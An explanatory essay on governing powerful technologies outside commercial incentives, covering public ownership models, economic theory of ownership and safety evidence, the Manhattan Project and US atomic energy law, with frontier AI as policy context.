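# Governing powerful technologies outside commercial incentives: public ownership, state programmes and mission-led bodies

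## What does it mean to separate a technology from commercial incentives?

Most new technologies reach their users through firms that expect to make money from them, but some powerful ones came from projects funded by governments or charities. The United States government ran the project that built the first atomic bombs. A group of European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and its member states still pay for it. Public agencies and a British medical charity, the Wellcome Trust, paid for the international project that sequenced the human genome. Investors did not choose the goal in any of these cases, and nobody had to show that the result would sell.

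A *commercial incentive* is the pressure on a developer to choose what earns revenue or raises the value of its shares. The pressure does not require greedy owners. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which compares private and state-led ways of building advanced AI, traces it to market competition, shareholders and finite cash reserves, and a firm with the most patient shareholders in the world can still run out of cash. *Decoupling* means arranging ownership, funding or control so that commercial incentives no longer determine how people develop the technology. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, use the word this way when they call for AI research "decoupled from the profit motive". They argue from post-growth economics, a school that rejects rising GDP as a goal for rich countries,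 but the word is useful without the school. (Environmental economists also speak of decoupling growth from ecological damage, which is a different subject.)

### How decoupling differs from regulation

Separating a technology from commercial incentives means giving its developer a reason to build it other than profit. Regulation leaves firms free to seek profit but limits how they may do it. Hajdari's *Public ownership of AI?* gives an example of each. In 1887 the railroads became the first American industry under federal regulation, after decades of anger at owners who charged farmers and small businesses punishing rates and gave large corporations better terms. The companies stayed private and kept earning what the rules allowed. France went further with electricity, which had been generated by roughly 200 private companies, transmitted by 100 and distributed by 1,150. Between 1944 and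 1946 the government *nationalized* gas, electricity and coal, meaning it transferred these industries from private to state ownership. The managers of the new Électricité de France answered to the state rather than to private shareholders.

Regulating a technology differs most from separating it from commercial incentives when a useful product would not sell. Common Wealth's *Take Back the Future* (2024) borrows an example from Nik Marda of Mozilla: the market is likely to supply AI tools that help landlords screen tenants, and less likely to supply tools that help renters screen landlords. A regulator can restrict the landlords' tool, but that will not produce one for renters. Somebody has to pay for the renters' tool, and a government or charity that does so is going beyond regulation.

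The boundary is blurry, though. A regulator that sets a power company's prices and orders it to serve every household has taken over many of its business decisions. When the state gradually gains this kind of control over private firms through contracts, reviews and legal powers, without taking ownership, it is called *soft nationalization*.

### Six questions about control

Scholars of public administration commonly sort organisations by ownership, funding and control. *Public or Private by Genetics or Design?* (Zolin and Kropp, 2008) reproduces Perry and Rainey's 1988 classification, which combines these three properties to get eight kinds of organisation. For a technology, "control" is too broad a category, because different people may choose the goal, hold the designs and inspect the plant. Splitting it up gives six questions.

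- Who owns the assets? Under *public ownership* a government or public body holds the factories, laboratories or computers and can decide how people use them. In 1921 Henry Ford bid for the American government's factories at Muscle Shoals on the Tennessee River and for a lease on its dam. Congress refused, as Kim recounts in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, later extended public control over the region's electricity.
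- Who pays? The money may come from taxpayers, customers, donors or investors. Public backing often brings a *soft budget constraint*, the expectation that someone will rescue a failing organisation, which weakens its reason to control costs or stop. Zolin and Kropp treat the prospect of rescue as a key sign of public control. By that standard Britain's air traffic control company stayed partly public after it passed into private hands, since the government helped it to avoid bankruptcy.
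- Who sets the goal? In 2005 the US Department of Homeland Security asked a digital library, built for several hundred people at a naval college, to open its service to about 180,000. The department was paying, so the library's plans changed.
- Who may use the results? GPS began as an American military system, and anyone with a receiver can now navigate by it.
- Who keeps the knowledge? Patents, designs, data and the experience of staff can stay with a company even when a government has bought the product. They can also stay with a country. During the First World War German restrictions kept the Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia out of American hands, and the United States fell back on a method that needed enormous amounts of electricity. That is why it was building a dam at Muscle Shoals.
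- Who checks safety? An organisation that inspects its own work has a conflict of interest whoever owns it. The US Federal Aviation Administration both runs air traffic control and regulates aviation safety. Elsewhere, as Lewis and Zolin (2004) describe in *The Public to Private Continuum Measure and the Role of Stakeholder Boards*, governments have moved the service into independent organisations and kept the safety oversight for themselves.

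Public ownership, public funding and protection from the market do not always go together. In Perry and Rainey's scheme, the aircraft maker Grumman was privately owned but relied on public money, while Airbus was publicly owned but relied on sales. The only one of their eight combinations without a known example was a publicly owned and funded organisation whose survival depended on the market. This is unsurprising, since a government will seldom let a body it owns and funds fail.

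A government can also make a smaller change by taking a *golden share*, a small shareholding that carries a veto over specified company decisions. The US government acquired one in U.S. Steel in 2025, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. It can now block some of the company's decisions, but U.S. Steel still sells steel for profit.

People who set up new bodies do not always consider all eight forms. The managers of the homeland security library considered only two, both under public ownership and public control. Zolin and Kropp attribute this to habit, because the library's parent organisations were public and its managers copied them. Zolin and Kropp's own scoring pointed to a privately owned body under public control. This is only one case, but it suggests that an institution can adopt its answers to the six questions as a set, without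 anyone considering each one separately.

### The main designs

Most ways of separating a technology from commercial incentives take one of six forms. The simplest is *public ownership*. In a *state-directed programme*, a government sets the goal and pays for the work, whoever carries it out. A *mission-led body* is an organisation with a legal duty to a stated purpose other than profit, such as a charity or foundation. A *public option* is a publicly provided service that competes with private ones, as the BBC competes with commercial broadcasters. With a *government shareholding*, the state owns part of a company that still operates commercially. A *jointly owned international body* belongs to several states.

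Two legal forms adopt features of the mission-led body. A *purpose trust* holds assets or voting rights to serve a purpose instead of named beneficiaries. A *public benefit corporation* is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Its commercial incentives remain, but the directors gain a legal basis for sometimes resisting them.

The usual answers run as follows, with plenty of exceptions.

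| Design | Who owns the assets? | Who pays? | Who sets the goal? | Who may use the results? | Who keeps the knowledge? | Who checks safety? | What replaces profit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public ownership | Government or public body | Taxpayers, customers or both | Ministers or a public board | Whoever the owner admits, often the general public | The public body | A separate regulator, or the owner itself | Orders and votes |
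| State-directed programme | The state, its contractors or both | Taxpayers | Government | Government first, others by permission | Agency and contractors, as their contracts provide | The agency in charge | Orders, in the name of security or prestige |
| Mission-led body | The charity or foundation | Donors, grants and fees | Trustees, under the charter | The people the charter is meant to benefit | The body, which may publish it | Trustees and outside regulators | A charter |
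| Public option | A public body owns its service; rivals own theirs | Taxpayers, users or both | The public body, for its own service only | Any eligible user | The public body; rivals keep theirs | Usually the same regulator as for rivals | Votes, plus a duty to serve |
| Government shareholding | Private investors and the state | Customers and investors, with some public money | The company's board, sometimes under a state veto | Paying customers | The company | The company and its regulators | Very little; security may decide a veto |
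| Jointly owned international body | Member states together | Member states | A council of members | Members, or everyone | Members jointly, or the public | The body and its host states | A founding treaty as charter, and prestige |

Substitutes for profit create their own pressures. A state that wants an advantage over its rivals also has reason to hurry, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out about national AI projects. Votes are a slow and imprecise signal of what people want. Lewis and Zolin explain that a public provider without paying customers has to guess which features people value. Users ask for more because they don't pay for it, and politicians cut the budget with little regard to what users need. One remedy is to replace the missing market with a board that includes the main groups of users. Someone also has to interpret a charter, and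 that person may be a minister or someone well outside ministers' control. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Shady Stork* cites a British scale that ranks bodies by how public they are and how independent they are from politicians, and places the BBC, the Bank of England and the UK Atomic Energy Authority in the grey area between government and business. Common Wealth wants far more democratic ownership of AI but is wary of state ownership, because governments have used new technology to extend surveillance.

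Government shareholding does the least to replace commercial incentives. The United States holds roughly 10% of the chipmaker Intel, which still designs and sells chips for profit. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a think tank, told CBS News that the referee now has "a personal stake in the teams". He worries that government officials will favour the firms they have invested in. A government that gains when a share price rises has acquired a commercial incentive of its own, which is nearly the opposite of separating the technology from such incentives.

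### A matter of degree

A defence ministry that buys all its aircraft from private contractors is probably the most familiar case of partial decoupling. The United States and several allies, for example, decided they wanted the F-35 fighter and paid for its development, while Lockheed Martin and its subcontractors earn money by building it. Partner countries are placed in three tiers according to how much they contributed, and their tier determines how much technology they receive, which subcontracts their firms can bid for and how early they get the aircraft. Governments therefore pay for the aircraft, set its purpose and control its use, but the companies hold much of the equipment and know-how. Lockheed Martin still seeks revenue, though from a small group of government buyers, and the programme's notorious delays and cost overruns suggest that such buyers do not automatically get good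 value for money.

Switzerland has organised its air traffic control in almost the opposite way. When Lewis and Zolin wrote, the state owned all but 0.15% of the operator, Skyguide, and effectively controlled it, but neither funded it nor guaranteed its debts, so Skyguide had to borrow on the private market like any company. In the United States, a government bureau did the same job with public money. The technology was much the same in both countries, so it cannot have determined how the service was organised and funded.

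*Public AI*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, applies the idea of a scale to AI. It describes six levels of "publicness", from a commercial service with some public features to fully public infrastructure. It advises governments to raise the level where they can rather than wait until they can reach the highest one, because even public projects depend on a few firms for chips and cloud services.

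Knowing only whether an organization is public or private does little to predict its results. *Dimensions of publicness and organizational performance* (2011), a review of academic studies, found that ownership, funding and control do affect efficiency and equity, but that the size and even the direction of the effect varied with the characteristics of the studies. The review suggests that management may matter more. These findings are a reason to assess each arrangement separately.

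### Why the question is live for AI

*Frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, comes mostly from a small group of companies, which also control much of the *compute*, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Some of their leaders have called for a slowdown, including Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, who urged the industry in September 2026 to let safety work catch up. Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which went public in November, took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. The company has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains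 since* (2026). Commitments of that size give a firm a strong reason to keep selling, even if its chief executive wants to slow down. Meanwhile, the US government has taken stakes in 41 companies, by the Cato Institute's count, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of firms such as OpenAI. Others oppose this direction, including Adam Thierer, whose *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, describes these demands as the latest round of a call for political control that has come with every major technological revolution.

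## Does removing the profit motive make a dangerous technology safer?

Firms take too many risks with other people's safety when they keep the gains and leave most of the losses to others. Suppose a company can earn $1 billion by releasing a product now, but there is a 3% chance that the product will cause $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $3 billion. The courts would make the company pay only a tenth of any damage, so its expected bill is $0.3 billion. The company releases the product because it gains $0.7 billion on average, but society loses an average of $2 billion ($3 billion of expected harm minus $1 billion of earnings).

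Now suppose a state agency runs the project. It counts all the expected harm, but it is racing a foreign rival and values winning at $2.5 billion. Adding that to the $1 billion of earnings and subtracting the $3 billion of harm leaves a gain of $0.5 billion, so the agency releases the product too.

The company and the agency need different remedies. If the courts made the company pay more than a third of the damage, its expected bill would exceed $1 billion and it would hold the product back. Higher damages would not change the agency's decision, because it already counts all the harm. It would wait only if winning were worth less than $2 billion to it, perhaps because the rival had agreed to wait as well. The courts can also collect only a limited amount from the company. A third of $100 billion is more than most companies are worth, and under *limited liability* shareholders can lose no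 more than they invested, so the victims bear whatever the company cannot pay.

A charity that counted all the harm and had no interest in the race would hold the product back if it knew the risk was 3%. But if its trustees believed the risk was 0.5%, they would expect only $0.5 billion of harm and go ahead. Removing the profit motive changes what an operator wants, but a well-intentioned operator can still misjudge a danger.

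The same arithmetic applies to spending on safety. Suppose a better test would cut the risk from 3% to 1%. Society would save $2 billion in expected harm, but the company would save only $0.2 billion, so it would not pay more than that for the test. A government could require the test in a contract or regulation, if it knew in advance which test to ask for.

### What a contract cannot specify

The best-known economic model of public and private ownership starts from the fact that governments seldom know in full what to ask for. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) considers a government that wants a service, such as a prison, and can either employ a manager to run it or hire a private owner. If a contract could describe the service completely, the choice would not matter, because the government could demand the same things of either. Real contracts are incomplete,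 so whoever owns the facility decides what the contract does not cover.

In the model, a manager can put effort into two kinds of new idea. Effort *e* on cutting costs saves *c(e)* but lowers the quality of the service by *b(e)*. Effort *i* on improving quality is worth *β(i)*, after subtracting the cost of providing the improvement. The effort costs the manager *e* + *i*. The contract covers neither kind of idea, so what the manager does depends on who has to agree to an idea and who gets the benefit.

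| Who chooses | What they maximise | Cost cutting | Quality improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ideal planner | c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i | The right amount | The right amount |
| Private owner | c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i | Too much | Too little |
| Public manager | (λ/2)[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i | Too little | Too little, and never more than the private owner |

The private owner does not count *b(e)*, the damage to quality, because the owner can cut costs without asking anyone and keep the whole saving, while the public suffers the worse service. Improvements are less rewarding because the government pays extra for them only if it agrees to. The two sides bargain and split the gain equally, so the owner counts half of *β(i)*.

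A public manager needs the government's permission for every change, including cost cuts, so the two sides consider the damage to quality when they bargain. But the manager has to share the gains from every idea. The manager's share depends on *λ* (lambda), the fraction of an idea's value that the government would lose if it had someone else carry the idea out. An irreplaceable manager has a *λ* of 1 and gets half the gain, while one who is easy to replace gets almost nothing and has little reason to think of improvements.

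Public ownership is better when it produces the larger total surplus, which means that the planner's sum comes out higher at the public manager's choices than at the private owner's:

c(e_G) − b(e_G) + β(i_G) − e_G − i_G > c(e_M) − b(e_M) + β(i_M) − e_M − i_M

Hart and colleagues show that government ownership is better when the damage from cost cutting almost cancels the saving, and either there is little scope for improving quality or the public manager is hard to replace. Private ownership, where the manager owns the facility, is better when cost cuts do little damage, or when there is little room to cut costs and public employees have weak incentives. Costs are always lower under private ownership, but quality can be higher or lower.

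As a made-up example, suppose that effort *e* saves 4√e, effort *i* adds quality worth 4√i, and *λ* is one half. Suppose also that cost cutting destroys quality worth a fixed share of what it saves. If that share is 10%, private ownership produces a surplus of 6.2 and public ownership about 3.2. If it is 90%, private ownership produces a loss of 0.2 and public ownership a surplus of about 1.8. Public ownership does better once the share exceeds about 63%. If the public manager is irreplaceable, that threshold falls to a third, so a government that lets its staff benefit from their ideas has a good case for running more things itself.

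Hart and colleagues assume that the damage from a cost cut never exceeds the saving, though they add that the opposite case is easy to analyse. Dangerous technologies break this assumption in a way that favours public ownership. In the release example, skipping a safe delay earned $1 billion but caused $3 billion of expected harm. A government that owned the facility would refuse permission to skip the delay, whereas a private owner would go ahead unless the government paid it to stop.

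That argument holds only if the government wants what society wants, and the agency in the release example did not. Hart and colleagues relax this assumption in two cases. A corrupt politician can sell a facility cheaply in return for a bribe, and so privatises too much. A politician who rewards friendly unions with jobs keeps too much in public hands. Neither case covers a government that values beating a rival and would therefore let its managers take risks that a benevolent owner would forbid. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* also questions the model's treatment of public managers, tracing their weak incentives to softer budgets and a lack of control, where Hart and colleagues simply assume that they are easier to replace.

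### From prisons to nuclear weapons

The model's test case was prisons, where even a long contract can leave much unspecified. In the 1990s the American Correctional Association had 463 standards for adult prisons. Its rules on food covered calories and the time between meals, but its rules on the use of force required little more than that guards use it as a last resort and file a report. Private prisons cost roughly 10% less per prisoner than public ones, mostly because they paid guards less.

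Hart and colleagues had little evidence on how the cheaper guards affected safety. A private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff over fifteen months, compared with 21 and 51 at two public prisons. It also reported 30 uses of force, compared with 4 and 6. The state rated all three prisons highly and attributed the gap partly to differences in reporting. The danger was clearer at an immigration detention centre in New Jersey. Its operator, ESMOR, had won the contract with a bid that assumed low wages, and it hired people who had guarded warehouses. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. The immigration service blamed cost cutting, though it had also failed to enforce the contract.

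Hart and colleagues would have private companies build weapons but keep nuclear weapons in public hands. They favour private manufacturers because new ideas matter a great deal in weapons design, and a government can test whether a missile flies as far as the contract requires. But a company that held the nuclear stockpile could demand a huge payment in an emergency, or even threaten the country with the weapons. A general could try the same thing, but the government can dismiss a general as soon as it becomes suspicious. With a company, it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, and by then it might be too late.

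Competition can solve the quality problem without public ownership if customers can judge what they are buying and take their money elsewhere. A school that cut its teaching budget too far would lose pupils. Competition works much less well for dangerous technologies, because the people at risk are often not the customers. Families who live downwind of a chemical plant do not choose it and can't punish it by buying less.

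### Charities and motivated staff

A firm can cheat even its own customers when they can't check what they have paid for. Henry Hansmann's *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) uses this problem to explain why charities and other non-profits exist. Someone who gives money to feed people in a distant country will probably never see the food arrive. A profit-making relief agency could deliver half of it and hand the savings to its shareholders. A non-profit may earn a surplus, but it may not distribute it to the people who control the organisation, a rule Hansmann called the *nondistribution constraint*. Donors therefore have more reason to trust a non-profit.

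In the terms of the prison model, the constraint weakens the reward for cutting costs, so it should reduce both harmful and useful cuts. It leaves other pressures in place. A non-profit still has to cover its bills, its managers may want higher salaries or a bigger organisation, and it can't sell shares, which makes a large project hard to finance. Hansmann's account is about the trust of donors and customers, but a charity that serves its patients faithfully could still harm other people, for example by polluting its neighbours' river.

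Staff may also care about something other than money. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak, 2005) models workers who value their organisation's mission, such as curing the sick or teaching in a particular religious tradition. A worwho shares the employer's mission works hard without a large bonus. Organisations with different missions can therefore do well by attracting people who agree with them. A hospital, for example, doesn't have to tie nurses' pay to a crude measure of output that would tempt them to neglect everything else.

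This helps with aspects of quality that a contract cannot describe. An engineer who cares about safety may report a fault that no inspector would have found. But Besley and Ghatak also point out that matching staff to a mission can entrench conservatism and resistance to new ideas, and the effect on risk depends on the mission. People who joined a weapons laboratory to beat an enemy may be the least willing to ask for a delay. The $2.5 billion value that the state agency placed on winning could equally represent the value that devoted staff place on their work.

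### Do public operators break the rules more often?

No single prediction about safety follows from these theories, so the evidence has to come from comparing public and private operators that do similar work under the same law. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) makes this comparison for the US Clean Air Act and Safe Drinking Water Act. It covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities serving at least 10,000 people from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities.

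They expected public operators to do worse, for reasons that have little to do with greed. A private utility can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, while the head of a public one has to persuade politicians to raise charges, which voters dislike. A fine is also less of a threat to a public body, which is unlikely to close and often has allies in the legislature. The Environmental Protection Agency could not credibly threaten to put the US Navy out of business, for example. The Tennessee Valley Authority resisted the Endangered Species Act when it built the Tellico Dam, lost in court, and then obtained an exemption by legislation. A regulator that fines a public body also takes money from the public it is supposed to protect.

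Konisky and Teodoro compared public and private operators, adjusting for facility type and size, past violations, local incomes and ethnic make-up, state, and year.

| Outcome | Public operators compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any clean-air violation during the year | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious ("high-priority") clean-air violation | About 20% more likely | Yes |
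| Drinking-water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Drinking-water testing and reporting violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after a clean-air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
| Fine after a clean-air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a drinking-water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The percentage increases in violations reflect small absolute differences. Public ownership raised the chance of each kind of clean-air violation by only about one percentage point. Water utilities of all kinds averaged 0.15 health violations a year, and public ownership added 0.02. When the comparison included every large source of air pollution, the difference was no longer statistically significant, which Konisky and Teodoro attribute to the variety of facilities. They still treat the result on formal drinking-water action as support for their theory because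 their data cover nearly every utility. That interpretation is generous, since a gap of this size could easily have arisen by chance.

Most of these facilities did not change ownership during the study, so some other difference between public and private ones could explain part of the result. Public hospitals, for example, often take patients whom nobody else will treat. Even so, the evidence counts against assuming that an operator without shareholders will follow safety rules more carefully. James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal went further in 1977, concluding that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible".

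### What happened when the profit motive grew stronger?

After states began to open their electricity markets in the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of America's commercial nuclear reactors to independent companies. The government had regulated the utilities' prices, but the new owners sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that these companies would cut corners on safety.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this with a *difference-in-differences* design. She measured the change in safety at the reactors that were sold and subtracted the change over the same period at those that were not, to remove any nationwide trend. Safety improved after the sales. In a summary for the London School of Economics' blog, Hausman (2014) reports fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions, less exposure of workers to radiation, and fewer "initiating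 events", which are unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction. She warns that the estimates are noisy because such events are rare. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had found that the sales also led the reactors to run more, raising output by ten percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

Her explanation is that a reactor is expensive to build and cheap to run. In a competitive market, each day of operation brings in far more than it costs, and a safety problem that closes the plant stops that income. A regulated utility had less to lose from a shutdown because it could charge customers for its costs plus a return. The new owners therefore had a reason to improve maintenance, which led to both more electricity and fewer faults.

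Later analysis weakened the evidence that safety improved. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of initiating events after correcting what they considered errors in the data and method. They found a much smaller and less significant effect, which was indistinguishable from chance when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, replied to their criticisms. The sales do not appear to have harmed everyday safety, but any benefit is uncertain.

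The reactor sales are also weaker evidence about state ownership than they may seem. Private investors owned the utilities that sold the reactors (Karney, 2019, *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*). Both groups of owners wanted profit, but the buyers stood to gain more from each extra hour of operation, so Hausman's study compares a stronger profit motive with a weaker one.

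Private-equity purchases of American nursing homes provide the same kind of test, and the result was bad. Private-equity funds buy companies with investors' money and a lot of debt, usually to sell them at a profit within a few years. Most American nursing homes already operated for profit, so the purchases mainly strengthened an existing incentive. Gupta, Howell, Yannelis and colleagues (2024), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, studied short stays in nursing homes by elderly patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme.

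Gupta and colleagues estimated that private-equity ownership of nursing homes raised deaths during the stay and the following 90 days by about 11%. Homes owned by private-equity funds took in healthier patients, which makes a simple comparison of death rates misleading. The study instead used the fact that people tend to choose a home near where they live. Two similar patients may therefore end up under different owners only because one lives closer to a home that a fund has bought. The fund-owned homes also employed fewer nurses and met fewer standards of care. The estimate applies to patients whose choice depended on distance and may not hold for others.

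### Why the results differ

The profit motive probably had such different effects on reactors and nursing homes mainly because a reactor's owner loses income every day that a breakdown keeps it shut, while a nursing home's owner saves wages as soon as the home cuts its nursing staff. A death that better nursing might have prevented seldom closes the home. It may not even damage the home's reputation, since families cannot easily tell that a frail relative died because there were too few nurses. Public water utilities have different incentives again, because they can hardly close and their customers have nowhere else to go.

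Fear of a shutdown works only if someone can order one. Hausman says that her result depends on a strict regulator that can close unsafe reactors, and that it might disappear if the rules became weaker. It might also fail at a plant near the end of its life, whose owner has little future income to protect and may skip repairs. The environmental regulators that Konisky and Teodoro studied had much less power over public bodies. Regulators also need independence, which is why critics objected to the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoting and regulating nuclear energy. But private ownership does not guarantee firm enforcement either, as the riot at the New Jersey detention centre showed.

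Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers could count. A breach of the rules is easy to record but may hurt nobody, as when a water utility sends in a test result late. Public utilities did worst on these violations. They are also the ones managers can most easily prevent, whereas contamination may come from a water source they didn't choose. Records also depend on honest reporting. In France, nuclear operators report their own safety incidents, and local committees monitor the operators. Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque, in *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, found that closer monitoring made plant managers report incidents more fully but did not significantly increase the care they took. A plant with more recorded incidents may therefore be no more dangerous than one with fewer.

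None of these studies measures the risk of a catastrophe, which matters most for a dangerous technology. Suppose 50 reactors each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown per year, and another 50 each have twice that chance. Over ten years, the expected number of meltdowns would be 0.05 in the first group and 0.1 in the second. Both groups would most likely have none, and no statistical method could tell them apart. Researchers have to count small faults instead and hope that these rise and fall with the risk of disaster.

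In the example at the start of this section, the company released its product because it expected to pay only $0.3 billion for the harm. Suppose that an accident would also close the company and cost it $25 billion in future profits. A 3% chance of that loss adds $0.75 billion to its expected costs, bringing them to $1.05 billion, and the company would hold the product back. A company close to bankruptcy has no such profits to protect and would still release the product.

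## How did the United States keep atomic energy out of private hands, and why did that end?

One of the main contractors on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, worked without profit or liability for damage. In December 1942 the chemical company DuPont agreed to design, build and run the project's plutonium plants for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The government would keep any patents and cover any losses. Critics had called DuPont a "merchant of death" for selling explosives in the First World War, and its managers wanted to avoid the same accusation.

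The US Army directed the work. General Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942 and chose DuPont within weeks. According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, he told the firm that the outcome of the war might depend on its answer. DuPont's engineers spent a week reviewing the research and concluded that regular production by 1945 was unlikely. The company accepted anyway, but insisted on complete control of the plutonium work. That suited Groves, who would otherwise have had to settle quarrels between the engineers and the university scientists.

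DuPont had a *cost-plus-fixed-fee* contract, under which the government pays whatever the work costs plus a fee agreed in advance. Unlike the private owner in Hart and colleagues' prison model, DuPont would have kept none of the savings from cutting costs. It therefore had no financial reason to skimp on quality, but also none to economise.

The project cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where several plants enriched uranium, cost $1.19 billion, and the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State cost $390 million. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, cost $74 million, about 4% of the total.

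The usual figure for the Manhattan Project's workforce is 125,000, the number employed at the peak in June 1944. Many more people worked on the project in total because turnover was high. At Hanford, a fifth of the construction workers left in an average month, some because of illness or the grim living conditions. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found a chart in a declassified army report that shows about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. He estimates that roughly half a million people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, though this assumes steady turnover and may count some people twice.

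General Kenneth Nichols, one of Groves's senior officers, recalled in an interview published by the Nuclear Museum that until 1945 only three members of the House of Representatives and three senators knew about the project. When other congressmen questioned the spending in the spring of 1945, the army offered a secret hearing at Oak Ridge. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, calls secrecy a blessing in disguise because it let Groves make decisions without worrying about ordinary politics, as long as the White House supported him. Secrecy also meant that hardly anyone outside the project could ask whether it should continue.

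DuPont made no profit at Hanford and had little reason to stay. It asked to leave in September 1945 and did so the following year, despite a plea from the Secretary of War, and General Electric took over. In 1950 the government asked DuPont to build new reactors for the hydrogen bomb at Savannah River in South Carolina. The company wanted full responsibility and a letter from President Truman saying that national security required the work. Its fee was again one dollar, and Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that the government had only just paid the dollar it owed for Hanford.

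### What the 1946 Act took away from business

In 1946 Congress turned the wartime arrangement into a peacetime law. The U.S. Congress, in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, gave "strengthening free competition in private enterprise" as one of its aims, and then made it almost impossible for private enterprise to take part. These were the main provisions:

- **A civilian commission (section 2).** Five commissioners, whom the President appointed with the Senate's consent, ran the Atomic Energy Commission and could hold no other job. It took over the army's plants, laboratories and staff in January 1947. A military committee could object to its decisions and, if the Secretary of War or the Navy agreed, take the dispute to the President. A joint committee of eighteen members of Congress supervised the commission.
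- **State-owned plants (section 4).** Nobody else could own a plant that made *fissionable material*, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. The only exception was research equipment too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Contractors could still operate the commission's plants, under frequent inspection.
- **State-owned material (section 5).** All fissionable material in the country became the commission's property, including any that someone might make later. The commission paid the previous owners. It could lend material to researchers and doctors, but never enough to build a weapon.
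- **Licences for use (section 7).** A company needed a licence to build or use any device that ran on atomic energy. Before issuing one for a new industrial use, the commission had to send Congress a report, through the President, and wait 90 days. It also had to refuse or restrict licences that would help a monopoly to grow.
- **Secrecy by default (section 10).** All data on atomic weapons, on making fissionable material and on using it for power counted as "restricted data" unless the commission decided that publication was safe. Leaking it in order to injure the United States could bring the death penalty. Anyone who wanted access first had to pass an FBI investigation.
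- **Limits on patents (section 11).** Nobody could patent an invention that was useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and the law cancelled existing patents of this kind in return for compensation. For peaceful uses, the commission could make the owner of an essential patent license it to others for a reasonable royalty.

The patent rules took away the reward for a private discovery, and the secrecy rules made it hard for a company to find out whether there was anything worth discovering. Companies could still mine uranium, for which the commission could guarantee a price, and earn fees for running the commission's plants. Universities and firms could also do research with its funding. The state monopoly covered the dangerous steps between the mine and the finished weapon or reactor.

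### Why one material was enough

The government could enforce its monopoly because a bomb required plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and nobody could make either one cheaply or secretly. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that readily sustains a chain reaction. It is chemically almost identical to the rest, so separating it took vast plants that a company could not have hidden. Two of the plants at Oak Ridge cost about half a billion dollars each. Oak Ridge and Hanford together accounted for 84% of the Manhattan Project's spending.

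The government could therefore track nuclear material instead of watching every physicist. It owned the plants, so it knew roughly how much material existed, and it could weigh what it lent out and demand it back. It also controlled the supply of ore by requiring a licence from anyone who sold or moved more than a trivial amount of mined uranium.

Congress found it easier to keep atomic energy out of private hands in 1946 because there was hardly any industry to displace. Nobody was selling atomic electricity yet, so a ban would not bankrupt anyone or anger customers.

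The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 stopped American companies from competing in atomic energy, but it did not prevent an arms race between governments. American law could only control material in America, and secrecy did not keep the knowledge there. Soviet spies had already taken designs from the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States had proposed international ownership of the most dangerous atomic plants, but the two countries could not agree.

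### How private firms returned

The government invited companies back into atomic energy because it was afraid of losing another race. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), forecasts in the early 1950s showed no urgent need for nuclear electricity, but officials worried that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop it first and win influence abroad. Thomas Murray, one of the commissioners, spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race". President Eisenhower also wanted to show that the technology behind the hydrogen bomb could do some good.

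The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors under licence and gave them access to much of the secret data. The commission offered research help and lent them fuel free of charge for seven years. Companies responded cautiously. By August 1955, five companies or groups of companies had announced plans for nuclear plants. Reactors cost much more to build than coal plants, and in 1957 a meeting of the American Management Association concluded that quick profits were unlikely for a decade.

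Some Democrats in Congress wanted the government to build the plants itself. In 1956 Representative Chet Holifield and Senator Albert Gore proposed six government-owned pilot reactors, each with a different design. Their bill failed narrowly. The commission preferred private plants, and the threat of another bill put pressure on it to show that they were on the way.

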